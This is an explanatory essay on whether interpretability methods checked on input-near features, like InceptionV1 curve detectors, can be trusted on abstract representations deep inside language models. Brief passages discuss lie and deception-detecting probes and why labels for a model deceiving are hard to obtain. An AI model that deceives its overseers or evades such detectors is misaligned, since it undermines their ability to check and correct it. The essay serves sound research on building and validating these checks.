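# Whether interpretability methods checked on features near the input can be trusted on abstract deep representations

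## What it means to check an interpretability method, and which layers allow it

Interpretability research tries to explain which properties of an image or a text the internal parts of a neural network respond to, and how those parts combine to produce an answer. Training sets the network's weights automatically, so no programmer can look up what a given part is for. Researchers instead propose a description of the part, such as "this unit responds to curves", and look for a way to test it.

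Some descriptions are much easier to test than others. To test whether certain units in an image classifier detect curves, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Curve Detectors*, drew artificial curves, varied their orientation and bend, and recorded how strongly the units responded. The responses could have shown that the description was wrong. It is harder to test whether a direction inside a language model represents "the speaker is lying", because the test needs cases in which the model was certainly deceiving someone and cases in which it was certainly honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field currently lacks such cases. A model that plays a deceitful character on request may be deceiving, or it may just be following the script. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, in which case its false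 statement is in a sense sincere.

Researchers use the same few tools to describe features near the input and abstract representations deep inside large models. They gained confidence in these tools on features like curves and single words, where they could see whether a description was right. They usually can't tell this for deep representations, and whether they should be as confident in the tools there is disputed.

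### Layers, activations and features

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights and passes on a new list. The numbers in the new list are called activations, and each measures how strongly one neuron fired. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes InceptionV1, the standard example in this kind of research. InceptionV1 is an image classifier that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. It takes in pixels and outputs a score for each category, with each layer building on the ones before.

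Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token embedding turns each token into a vector, the layers revise that vector, and a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. People can therefore read a network's inputs, which are pixels or tokens, and its outputs, which are category names or tokens. The middle layers are those far enough from both that their contents match neither.

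A layer's activations mark a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. Most interpretability researchers take a feature, meaning a property that the network represents, to be a direction in that space. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. The idea that features are directions has a good record but remains an assumption. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) cites some evidence that networks represent certain concepts non-linearly.

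A feature is input-near if it has a direct definition in pixels or tokens, as an edge, a curve or a particular word does. Features with no simple definition of that sort, such as "this statement is false", are abstract.

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, which makes them hard to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which share no visual element. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret, because a weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible links.

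The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more than two, but they interfered with one another, so one active feature looked like faint activity in its neighbours. Olah and colleagues had already seen something similar in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect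 dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture.

### The tools

Feature visualization adjusts an input image until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. Olah and colleagues treat the result as causal evidence, because everything in the finished image is there to make the unit fire more.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight existing linear probes for truth, lying and deception, each of which uses a single direction in the activations. One was trained on simple factual statements labeled "true" or "false".

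The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a response to superposition. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of dictionary entry i, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that entry on input x. Training penalises both reconstruction error and large values of fᵢ, which pushes almost all of them to zero on any given input. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and is a candidate feature of the network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) bases its detailed analysis on 4,096 latents from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. Within a year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported a dictionary of 34 million latents trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with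 fewer than 300 active on an average token.

Ablation means removing a unit, latent or direction, usually by setting it to zero, and then running the rest of the network to see what changes. When Bricken and colleagues removed a latent for Arabic script, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse.

### Where a known answer can come from

To check any of these tools, a researcher needs ground truth, an answer known independently of the method under test. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes ground truth about the world, meaning which properties of a case determine its correct label, from ground truth about the model, meaning what actually drives its prediction, even if that is a spurious correlation. Interpretability needs the second kind, but as Anwar and colleagues observe, the details of a model's internal reasoning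 are typically not known beforehand. Researchers therefore have to get the answer from one of three other sources.

The input is the most convenient place to check an interpretability method. Bricken and colleagues could test their Arabic latent because a simple program can decide which tokens are Arabic. Arabic script occupies well-defined blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. Arabic tokens make up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they chose such latents because they were easy to analyse, and that a comparable program for text about fantasy games, for example, would be hard to write.

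Templeton and colleagues then ran into that difficulty in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which they had chosen because they expected to find abstract features there. They reported that the token-based check "does not generalize to more abstract features", so they instead asked Claude 3 Opus to rate from 0 to 3 how well a description fitted the text on which a latent fired. This measurement is useful, but it relies on another model's judgment rather than a known answer.

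For lying, a common substitute is to let the instruction supply the label: tell the model to be honest in half the trials and deceptive in the other half, and train the probe to tell the halves apart. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) works out how often that label agrees with "the model lied". If d_honest is the rate at which the model lies under the honest instruction and d_deceptive the rate under the deceptive one, the agreement is

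½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive].

Suppose a model lies in 10% of trials when told to be honest and in 60% when told to deceive. If the trials are split evenly between the two instructions and labeled by instruction, a quarter of the labels used to train a probe for lying will be wrong.

Output labels are another source of known meanings. Training ties a unit in the last layer of an image classifier to a label like "beagle", so researchers can test methods such as feature visualization on units whose meaning they already know. The logit lens provides a looser check in language models. It multiplies a latent's direction by the unembedding matrix to list the tokens the latent would promote if it acted directly on the output.

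We can roughly measure how far these two readable ends extend into a network. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma-2 language models, about 6,800 in all, and took each latent's top twenty logit-lens tokens. A latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear in that list. Its output score reflects how much amplifying the latent raises the model's probability for the listed tokens. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between.

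The low scores show that the vocabulary can't be used to check what latents in these layers represent, from either the input or the output side. They don't show that the latents are meaningless. Both measures count tokens, and there is no reason to expect a latent for something like an inner conflict (Templeton and colleagues report one) to match twenty particular tokens.

The remaining option is to build a network for which the correct answer is already known. Elhage and colleagues invented the five features in their tiny network so they would know the answer, and Bricken and colleagues called such toy models crucial to their early progress. Researchers then have to argue that the constructed network resembles the trained one.

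### What "it works" can mean

Saying that a method works on deep layers could mean that its description of a unit predicts when the unit fires, that the description predicts what happens when a researcher changes the unit, or that the model uses the described feature to produce its answers. People tend to conflate these claims, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Even for simple latents, what makes a latent fire can differ from what amplifying it does. Arad and colleagues show one that fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it makes the text collapse into repetitions of "school", as though the last word had been "primary", rather than making the model write about primary things. Another latent has an input score of zero, but amplifying it reliably brings hair into the story. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh,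 Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well descriptions of thousands of latents and neurons predicted both firing and effect. For the firing test, a language model read the description and wrote sentences that should and should not activate the unit. For the effect test, a judge had to pick out the text the model had written under that unit's influence from texts written under the influence of two others. Descriptions based on activating inputs, which most automated pipelines use, generally predicted firing better and effects worse than descriptions based on the tokens the unit promotes, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percent. Combining the two usually beat using either alone.

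A sparse autoencoder is trained only on a model's activations, not on its output. Bricken and colleagues point out that a latent could therefore, in theory, reflect structure in the text that has no bearing on what the network does. Effects have an advantage as evidence here, because that explanation becomes much less likely if removing the latent changes the output in the expected way.

It is harder to show that a model uses the information a method finds, and this is the usual difficulty with probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that activations can carry leftover information that no later layer reads. A probe will still find it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a direct test on a model that answers "True" or "False". The experimenters split the activations just before the answer into latents, ranked them by their weight in a probe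 and separately by how sensitive the answer was to them, and then ablated different groups. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer far more often than ablating the same number that ranked high only for the probe, or the same number chosen at random. The shared group's influence is unsurprising, since sensitivity helped to select it. The more informative result is that a large probe weight alone was such a poor sign of influence.

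Forcing a latent to many times its normal value can change the output even if the model never relies on that latent in ordinary operation. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses a stricter test. It edits the activations to represent a red mug as higher up, then checks whether the model acts as it does when shown an image in which the mug is higher. This comparison is possible because researchers can generate the image. The same test for "the speaker is lying" would need a matching text that differs only in whether the speaker lies, and identifying one requires the labels that are missing.

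*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses further criteria from the philosopher Harding, including that the system must use the information for its task and that the activations must be able, at least in principle, to get the property wrong. The article rejects the requirement that error be possible. If Harding is right, though, interpretability methods are harder to check, because a representation of falsehood should sometimes respond to a true statement that the model mistakes for a false one, and a test against the facts would count that as a failure of the method.

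### Why the work began near the input

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, the follow-up to *Zoom In*, sorts all 1,056 neurons in the model's first five layers into families. It starts with these layers because they are easy to study. They lie close to the input, their circuits (sets of features and the weights that connect them) are only a few layers deep, and they have few distinct neurons. Each of these properties also makes checking easier, since a researcher can draw the stimulus, trace a unit's inputs back to the pixels, and look at every neuron instead of a favourable sample.

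In the survey, the descriptions grow more complicated with each layer. Nearly all of the first layer detects edges or colour contrast. The second adds edge detectors that tolerate small shifts in position. About a quarter of the third layer's units detect lines, and others detect tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer, mixed3a, has full curve detectors, as well as detectors for small circles and triangles. The fifth, mixed3b, has detectors for object boundaries and crude heads.

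Units became harder to sort in that fifth layer, mixed3b. The researchers noted that many have no simple low-level description and are not yet specific to anything high-level. Some seem to be on the way to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to much else. Labels were also an unreliable guide. One unit correlated best with cats but, on inspection, appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. Mixed3b still counts as early vision and is well short of the middle of the network.

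The catalogue was also incomplete, even for the early layers it covered. The researchers had spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons, and they regarded some of their families as just convenient groupings. Four years later, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers and found more curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, as well as cleaner components inside some polysemantic neurons. Good checks near the input can confirm a description, but they don't guarantee that the method has found every feature.

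Researchers disagree about whether these methods can be trusted in deeper layers. Some think they can, because networks build deep features from shallow ones and the same kinds of evidence can still be gathered with more effort. Others think success near the input is a poor guide to the middle layers, because early features were easy to identify due to a simplicity that abstract features lack. A third group thinks depth matters less than the missing checks, and that a method can be trusted at any layer where it can be tested against a known answer.

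## The view that the methods carry over to deeper layers

The case for trusting the methods in deeper layers starts with *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay in which Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that researchers can study both rigorously. They called these claims speculative. Many researchers at the time doubted that networks contained detectors for things like ears or faces, and suspected that apparent object detectors were really texture detectors. Olah and colleagues replied that they had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and had usually found a simple explanation, even for neurons that looked mysterious at first.

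"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" builds its argument on curve detectors because they lie between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepted, and detectors for faces or cars, which many people did not. It gives seven arguments that the units really detect curves. None is specific to curves, and the paper presents them as a general toolkit for testing what any feature does.

### Seven arguments for a curve detector

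The units are ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, at its own preferred orientation.

1. Feature visualization: optimizing an image to make one of the units fire reliably produces a curve.
2. Dataset examples: the ImageNet pictures that make a unit fire strongly contain curves at the expected orientation. Pictures that make it fire moderately tend to contain flatter or slightly rotated curves.
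3. Synthetic stimuli: the units respond to drawn curves near the expected orientation, and don't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. Joint tuning: as a researcher rotates a picture, one unit gradually stops firing and the next one in the family starts. Together they cover the full circle.
5. Implementation: the weights into a unit spell out a way of detecting curves. Simpler curve detectors from the layer before excite it at each point along the arc if they have a similar orientation, and inhibit it if they have the opposite one.
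6. Use: the units in later layers that draw on the curve detectors are ones that involve curves, such as detectors for circles and spirals.
7. Handwritten reimplementation: a researcher who sets all the weights by hand, following this account of the algorithm, gets units that behave much like the originals.

The first four arguments need only the network's responses, while the last three depend on its weights. No single argument would be enough. Feature visualization shows what activates a unit most strongly, but not how the unit behaves on ordinary pictures. Dataset examples show ordinary behaviour, but they can't show whether a unit responds to a curve or to something that often appears with it. For example, many of the pictures that most activated one of these units were of clocks. Drawings of curves avoid this problem because they contain no clocks.

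The handwritten version is the most demanding test, because a researcher who had misunderstood the algorithm would probably have built something that didn't detect curves. A small program set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers to build curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the artificial and natural units on drawn curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations, although the artificial ones were less robust to changes in colour and texture. This shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but the network may also do other things. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the real circuit has many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand.

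### One curve detector in detail

The team examined one of the ten neurons, unit 3b:379, much more closely. One researcher sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to them. The sample drew equally on each band of activation, so it included both weak and strong responses. His labels closely matched the unit's activity. Many images he had marked as unrelated still activated the unit, but when the team traced which part of the image was responsible, they often found a faint curve he had missed.

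Drawn curves gave clearer results. The best produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on the dataset. The team also drew sharp angles and rounded them in stages until they became arcs. The unit's strongest response rose at every stage, which is evidence against it firing for any shape with the right slope.

The unit's weak responses are harder to account for. It fires in only about 11% of cases, and when it does fire it usually fires weakly. Strong responses are so rare that most of the images counted as curves fall among those where the unit barely fired or didn't fire at all. The researchers blamed this partly on labeling errors. They also argued that counting images is the wrong measure, because a barely active unit has little influence on later layers. They instead weighted each level of activation a by its size, so that the share due to curves is

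E[a · 1(curve)] / E[a],

where 1(curve) is 1 for an image labeled as a curve or imperfect curve and 0 otherwise. This share came to 55%. The researchers thought the remainder consisted of labeling errors and noisy images that made the unit misfire. That may well be right, given the faint curves they had already found, but it means that almost half of the expected activation of one of the best-studied neurons in InceptionV1 rests on an explanation, with no label to back it up.

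Barely perceptible changes in a drawn curve's orientation or bend could also shift the unit's response by several standard deviations. The team found the same fragility in edge filters as early as the second layer. "Detects curves" therefore describes the unit's behavior well across many images, but it can be wrong for a particular image.

Investigating the curve detectors took months, although the researchers had expected the whole family to take a week. They didn't think every neuron would need the same treatment. By their account, they had understood the basics at first glance from feature visualizations and dataset examples, which take seconds to look up, and the long investigation confirmed that impression. This agreement is an important part of the case for deeper layers. If quick and slow tests keep agreeing where researchers can run both, researchers have some reason to rely on the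 quick ones where they can't run the slow ones. But the agreement comes from early layers, so using it as evidence about deeper layers already assumes that the quick tests transfer.

Another worry is that researchers recognised curve detectors only because they expected to find them, since neuroscientists had already found such cells in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in the layer before, mixed3a, that nobody had expected. They respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues thought that all seven arguments would work on these neurons with small changes. So the methods aren't limited to features that people can guess in advance, but a researcher can still define this contrast between fine detail and smooth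 texture in pixels and draw it.

### From curves to dog heads

Olah and colleagues' main example of a high-level feature is a unit that appears to detect dog heads from any angle. A dog head has no simple definition in pixels, so this unit is a better test of whether the methods carry over to deeper layers than a feature near the input would be.

Feature visualizations and dataset examples are as easy to produce for this deeper unit as for curve detectors. Optimizing an image for the unit produces an impossible geometry, but the image is still informative about what the unit responds to, and the dataset examples fit the description. Olah and colleagues considered these two kinds of evidence together already quite strong, because feature visualization shows what causes the unit to fire and dataset examples would probably reveal any other kind of picture that also does. Critics have since questioned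 how far feature visualization can be trusted. Dataset examples also depend more on human judgment at this depth, because a person has to decide what the pictures have in common.

Synthetic stimuli are still possible but take more work. The main set of drawn curves could be generated from two numbers, orientation and curvature. For dog heads, Olah and colleagues suggested rendering a 3D model from different angles, which varies the viewpoint but not the breed, fur or lighting unless someone models those too. They conceded that some of their approaches "become a lot of effort" for more abstract features. Joint tuning in its original form doesn't apply to the dog-head unit either, because a unit that responds to heads from every angle has no neighbour that takes over as the head turns.

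"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" says that arguments from weights remain easy to apply to high-level features, and expects them to make up for other tests that become harder there. Its example is a dog-head unit whose circuit spans four layers. Over three of them, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and units at the end respond to either. The weights also show where the parts have to be, since a unit for "head with neck" responds to a head only on the correct side of the neck.

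The separate pathways are evidence that this circuit doesn't just look for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, which is how sceptics who stressed texture would have expected a network to recognise dogs at any angle. The team also tested the account by removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks, and the model then misclassified animals facing right.

The evidence for the dog-head circuit is weaker than the evidence for curves. *Zoom In* includes a handwritten reimplementation of the curve detectors but not of the dog-head circuit, and Olah and colleagues noted that parts of the head also influence the later units through more direct routes that skip the left and right pathways. A dog's head is also an easy high-level feature to check, because anyone can see whether a picture contains one. Researchers can compare the dataset examples, the 3D renderings and the effects of removing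 a unit with what is in the image. For a feature like "this statement is false" inside a language model, they can't be sure which examples should activate it, so they have to rely mostly on the circuit arguments.

### Reading each layer from the one before

The circuit arguments suggest a way to reach layers where direct tests are unavailable. A neuron in InceptionV1 computes

aⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ + bⱼ),

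where the aᵢ are activations in the previous layer, wᵢⱼ are the weights from those neurons and bⱼ is a constant. Olah and colleagues reasoned that if researchers understand the features in two neighbouring layers, they should also be able to understand the connections between them.

The argument for deeper layers works by induction. Researchers can establish what the early features represent by testing them directly. If they know what the features in layer n represent and know the exact weights, they can work out what each feature in layer n+1 responds to. They can repeat this step to reach any depth. Neuroscientists usually can't do this with a brain because they don't have a complete list of its connections, but anyone with a copy of a network can read all of its weights.

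This works only if each step is very reliable. Suppose researchers describe a feature correctly 95% of the time when their descriptions of the previous layer are correct. Suppose also that any error makes the next description wrong. The chance that a description is right after ten layers is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To keep it at 90%, they would need to be right about 99% of the time at every layer.

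Real errors may be smaller than the illustration assumes, since a description that misses some detail could still be good enough for reading the next layer. Researchers can also correct mistakes along the way, because dataset examples are available at every layer and don't depend on earlier descriptions. But errors can also be systematic. A wrong idea about a family of features would affect every feature built from that family, and reading more of the same weights wouldn't expose the mistake.

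Interpreting a layer from the one before it can require other evidence, as with one unit in the layer after mixed3b. The unit looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with confusing extra responses at two other angles. Dataset examples showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Calling it a curve detector wasn't exactly false, but it missed what was new in that layer. The team saw this as an example of how subjective interpretation can become where the network moves from shapes to objects. Someone who describes units only in terms of the previous layer's features could make this kind of mistake repeatedly.

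Polysemantic units are a more basic problem. The induction depends on each feature in layer n having one meaning, and a weight from the unit for cats and car fronts has several interpretations. Researchers can also lose a clean description they had already found. For example, InceptionV1 builds a car detector from wheels and windows, then spreads it over dog units in the next layer. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge and hoped someone would find a way to unfold them into separate features.

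### Sparse autoencoders on the old curve detectors

Sparse autoencoders are the most prominent attempt at that unfolding. Gorton tested them on the five early layers of InceptionV1, whose features researchers already knew a good deal about. She trained them on activations from those layers and examined the resulting latents with feature visualization, dataset examples and the same kind of drawn curves the original team had used.

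Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations that none of those neurons covered. The original researchers had noticed these gaps and suspected that neurons responding to two different curve orientations helped fill them. When Gorton decomposed one of these "double curve" neurons, the three latents that contributed most were two single-curve detectors and a leftover double-curve detector. She suspected that the leftover detector was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on activity. The double-curve latent grew weaker and the two single-curve latents grew stronger, as she would expect if the single curves were the real components.

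This is good evidence because the method could have failed visibly. An autoencoder that didn't recover the known curve detectors, or that filled the gaps with latents that ignored drawn curves, would have looked unreliable. There was also a prediction to test, that a complete family of curve detectors should cover every orientation. Gorton's results support the view that sparse autoencoders, which had recently extracted interpretable features from language models, also find real structure in a vision model. They also support the view that some of the polysemantic neurons blocking the induction can be separated into cleaner features.

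She presented examples and didn't claim to have tested systematically how often this happens. InceptionV1 divides each layer into parallel branches, and in the two later layers she studied, she trained the autoencoders on only one of these branches. Later experiments showed that features spread across branches more than she had assumed. The check also depends on drawn curves. For an equally strong test of latents for abstract features, researchers would need a family of features whose members they could all predict, and a way to produce a stimulus for each one.

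### Attribution graphs

The most ambitious recent version of the argument comes from Anthropic's work on language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's neurons with learned features and traced how those features affect each other.

Language models like these alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, with only a few features active at a time, so it can stand in for that layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

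Swapping the transcoder in for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. To study a particular prompt, the researchers freeze the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model and add error terms that make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong. Direct effects between features are then simple sums. The input to a feature t, before its threshold, is

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛ→ₜ,

where s ranges over everything earlier that feeds into t, aₛ is how active s is, and wₛ→ₜ is the strength of the link on this prompt. An attribution graph draws each term as an arrow. This resembles the induction from one layer to the next, except that it uses learned features instead of neurons and allows links that skip layers.

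The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. An automatic procedure removes the least influential parts, typically reducing the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by hand, and group those that play similar roles.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using 30 million features. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

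The graph showed both an indirect route to the answer and a direct one. In the indirect route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying the name of a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also had direct links to the answer. The Texas features make the example relevant to middle layers, because the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

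The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original model. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for saying a capital led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

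To change the intermediate step, they first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is better evidence than the labels alone. If the model had relied entirely on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas should have made no difference or caused an arbitrary error. Instead, the model gave the answer that the two-step account predicts. The example is unusually easy to check because the expected answer comes from well-known geography, namely which state Dallas is in and what the capital of California is.

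Lindsey and colleagues also found intermediate features that are harder to guess from the prompt. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active on the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. For people who hold that the methods carry over, results like this matter more than the Dallas case, because the tools revealed something about the middle of the network that a researcher might not have thought to test.

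### How well the graphs hold up

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They described their published cases as a biased sample of successes, and said that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They warned against relying on the method for safety. It could easily miss a problem, so finding nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

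Some of the failures come from what the graphs leave out. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. They also gave the model a garbled request for malicious code. Nearly every node on the garbled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

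Measurements on a small 18-layer research model bear directly on the induction. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or found very easy. Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed both models in the same way and compared how the effects spread. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Errors therefore accumulate with depth, as in the earlier calculation, although the 0.8 can't be used there because it isn't the share of descriptions that are correct. Error terms make the two models agree on the original prompt, but they don't guarantee that the models respond alike to a change.

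The way Ameisen and colleagues set up their interventions makes it almost certain that suppressing a feature will have the predicted effect on features directly linked to it, so that effect confirms little. Effects further along are the real test, above all whether the model's answer changes as expected. The researchers also often had to push features well beyond their normal range, and they usually chose the layer where the intervention worked best. The change to "Sacramento" holds up fairly well despite these concerns, because the output is easy to interpret and comes from the original model. It shows that the Texas features can carry the intermediate step, but it is weaker evidence of how much the original answer depended on them and how much on the direct link.

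The team could check labels for abstract features completely in arithmetic, because they could run all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature fired. They found that they had mislabeled many features when they relied on text examples alone. One feature looked as if it responded to any sum ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They concluded that the problem must be much worse for the many subtle variations of refusal, where they couldn't test every case. Dataset examples and exhaustive tests had agreed for the curve detectors but often disagreed for addition, which weakens the argument that quick tests will be good enough in the middle of a network.

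Cross-layer transcoders may also distort the number of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test on a small network that the researchers had built, so they knew its true computation. The network first computed intermediate results from its inputs, then combined them in a second stage. The transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly but represented the second stage as coming straight from the inputs. Its training penalises active features, and the penalty is smaller when an early feature writes to several later layers than when new features activate there. This bias hides real steps but doesn't obviously add false ones, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step. However, a graph showing a direct route is weak evidence that the model takes one.

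### Later work

Other groups have since taken up attribution graphs. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to models that process images as well as text, and still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues found that a trained researcher could usually grasp a graph within an hour or two, but in *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an outside researcher describes spending several days annotating activations by hand to work through the Dallas graph.

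A different technique, the Jacobian lens, has also found intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises for general readers, uses it to pick out representations that a model is ready to put into words. The researchers report that these representations carry the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. *Small models have a global workspace* describes an independent attempt to repeat the readout and swap tests in five smaller models, using two-step questions. It reports only 7 to 37 correctly answered questions at each point of the comparison, and no question that all five models got right. Agreement between two techniques would make it less likely that steps like Texas are an artefact of transcoders, but a few dozen questions can't show much about which models take such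 steps.

The most direct follow-up to the seven arguments concerns the sixth, that a feature's use in later layers helps to show what it is. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, studied features that seem alike by the usual descriptions. For a prompt asking the colour of grass, two middle-layer features both fired on "green" in similar texts and promoted tokens related to green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The features they feed into explained the difference. The one whose suppression changed the answer to red fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other fed into features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and suppressing it changed the model's answer when the question was about the code for green.

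Goel and colleagues then tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activated each feature. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes barely lowered the score, to 0.446. Adding the downstream features instead lowered it to 0.381, and using all three kinds of information lowered it to 0.355.

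Ten groups is a small sample, and Goel and colleagues presented the results as preliminary. They also chose features that look alike, which made the test harder than picking out an ordinary feature. Even so, on these features the text examples predicted effects hardly better than guessing, while the circuit evidence gave a modest improvement. This lends some support, in the middle layers of a language model, to Olah and colleagues' expectation that circuits would help most where other arguments become difficult, but the circuit evidence helped far less than the weights did for curves.

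## The view that success near the input is a poor guide to the middle

Sceptics think the methods did well on curves largely because curves are easy. Their argument has four premises:

1. Researchers can generate test cases for an early feature by varying a few numbers, as they did with drawn curves. No short list of numbers generates every false statement.
2. Researchers often know in advance what to look for. Neuroscientists had already found cells for edges and curves in animals. They have no similar catalogue for brain areas further from the senses, where a neuron's response often depends on a combination of several things (mixed selectivity).
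3. The path from the input is short, so researchers can trace a unit back to the pixels through a few layers of weights.
4. Edges and curves are easy to see in almost any picture. A method that just copies structure from its input will therefore seem to describe an early layer correctly.

People who hold this view conclude that success on early features is weak evidence about abstract ones. The methods might still work in the middle layers, but the curve results would give little reason to think so.

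Bayes' rule makes this more precise. Let R be "the method is reliable on abstract features" and S be "the method succeeded on curves". Then

odds of R after S = odds of R before S × P(S | R) / P(S | not R).

Suppose R has a prior probability of 50%, and a method that is reliable on abstract features would certainly succeed on curves. If an unreliable method would also succeed on curves 90% of the time, a success raises the probability of R to only about 53%. If an unreliable method would succeed just 10% of the time, a success raises it to about 91%. The four premises are reasons to think that an unreliable method's success rate on curves is closer to 90% than to 10%.

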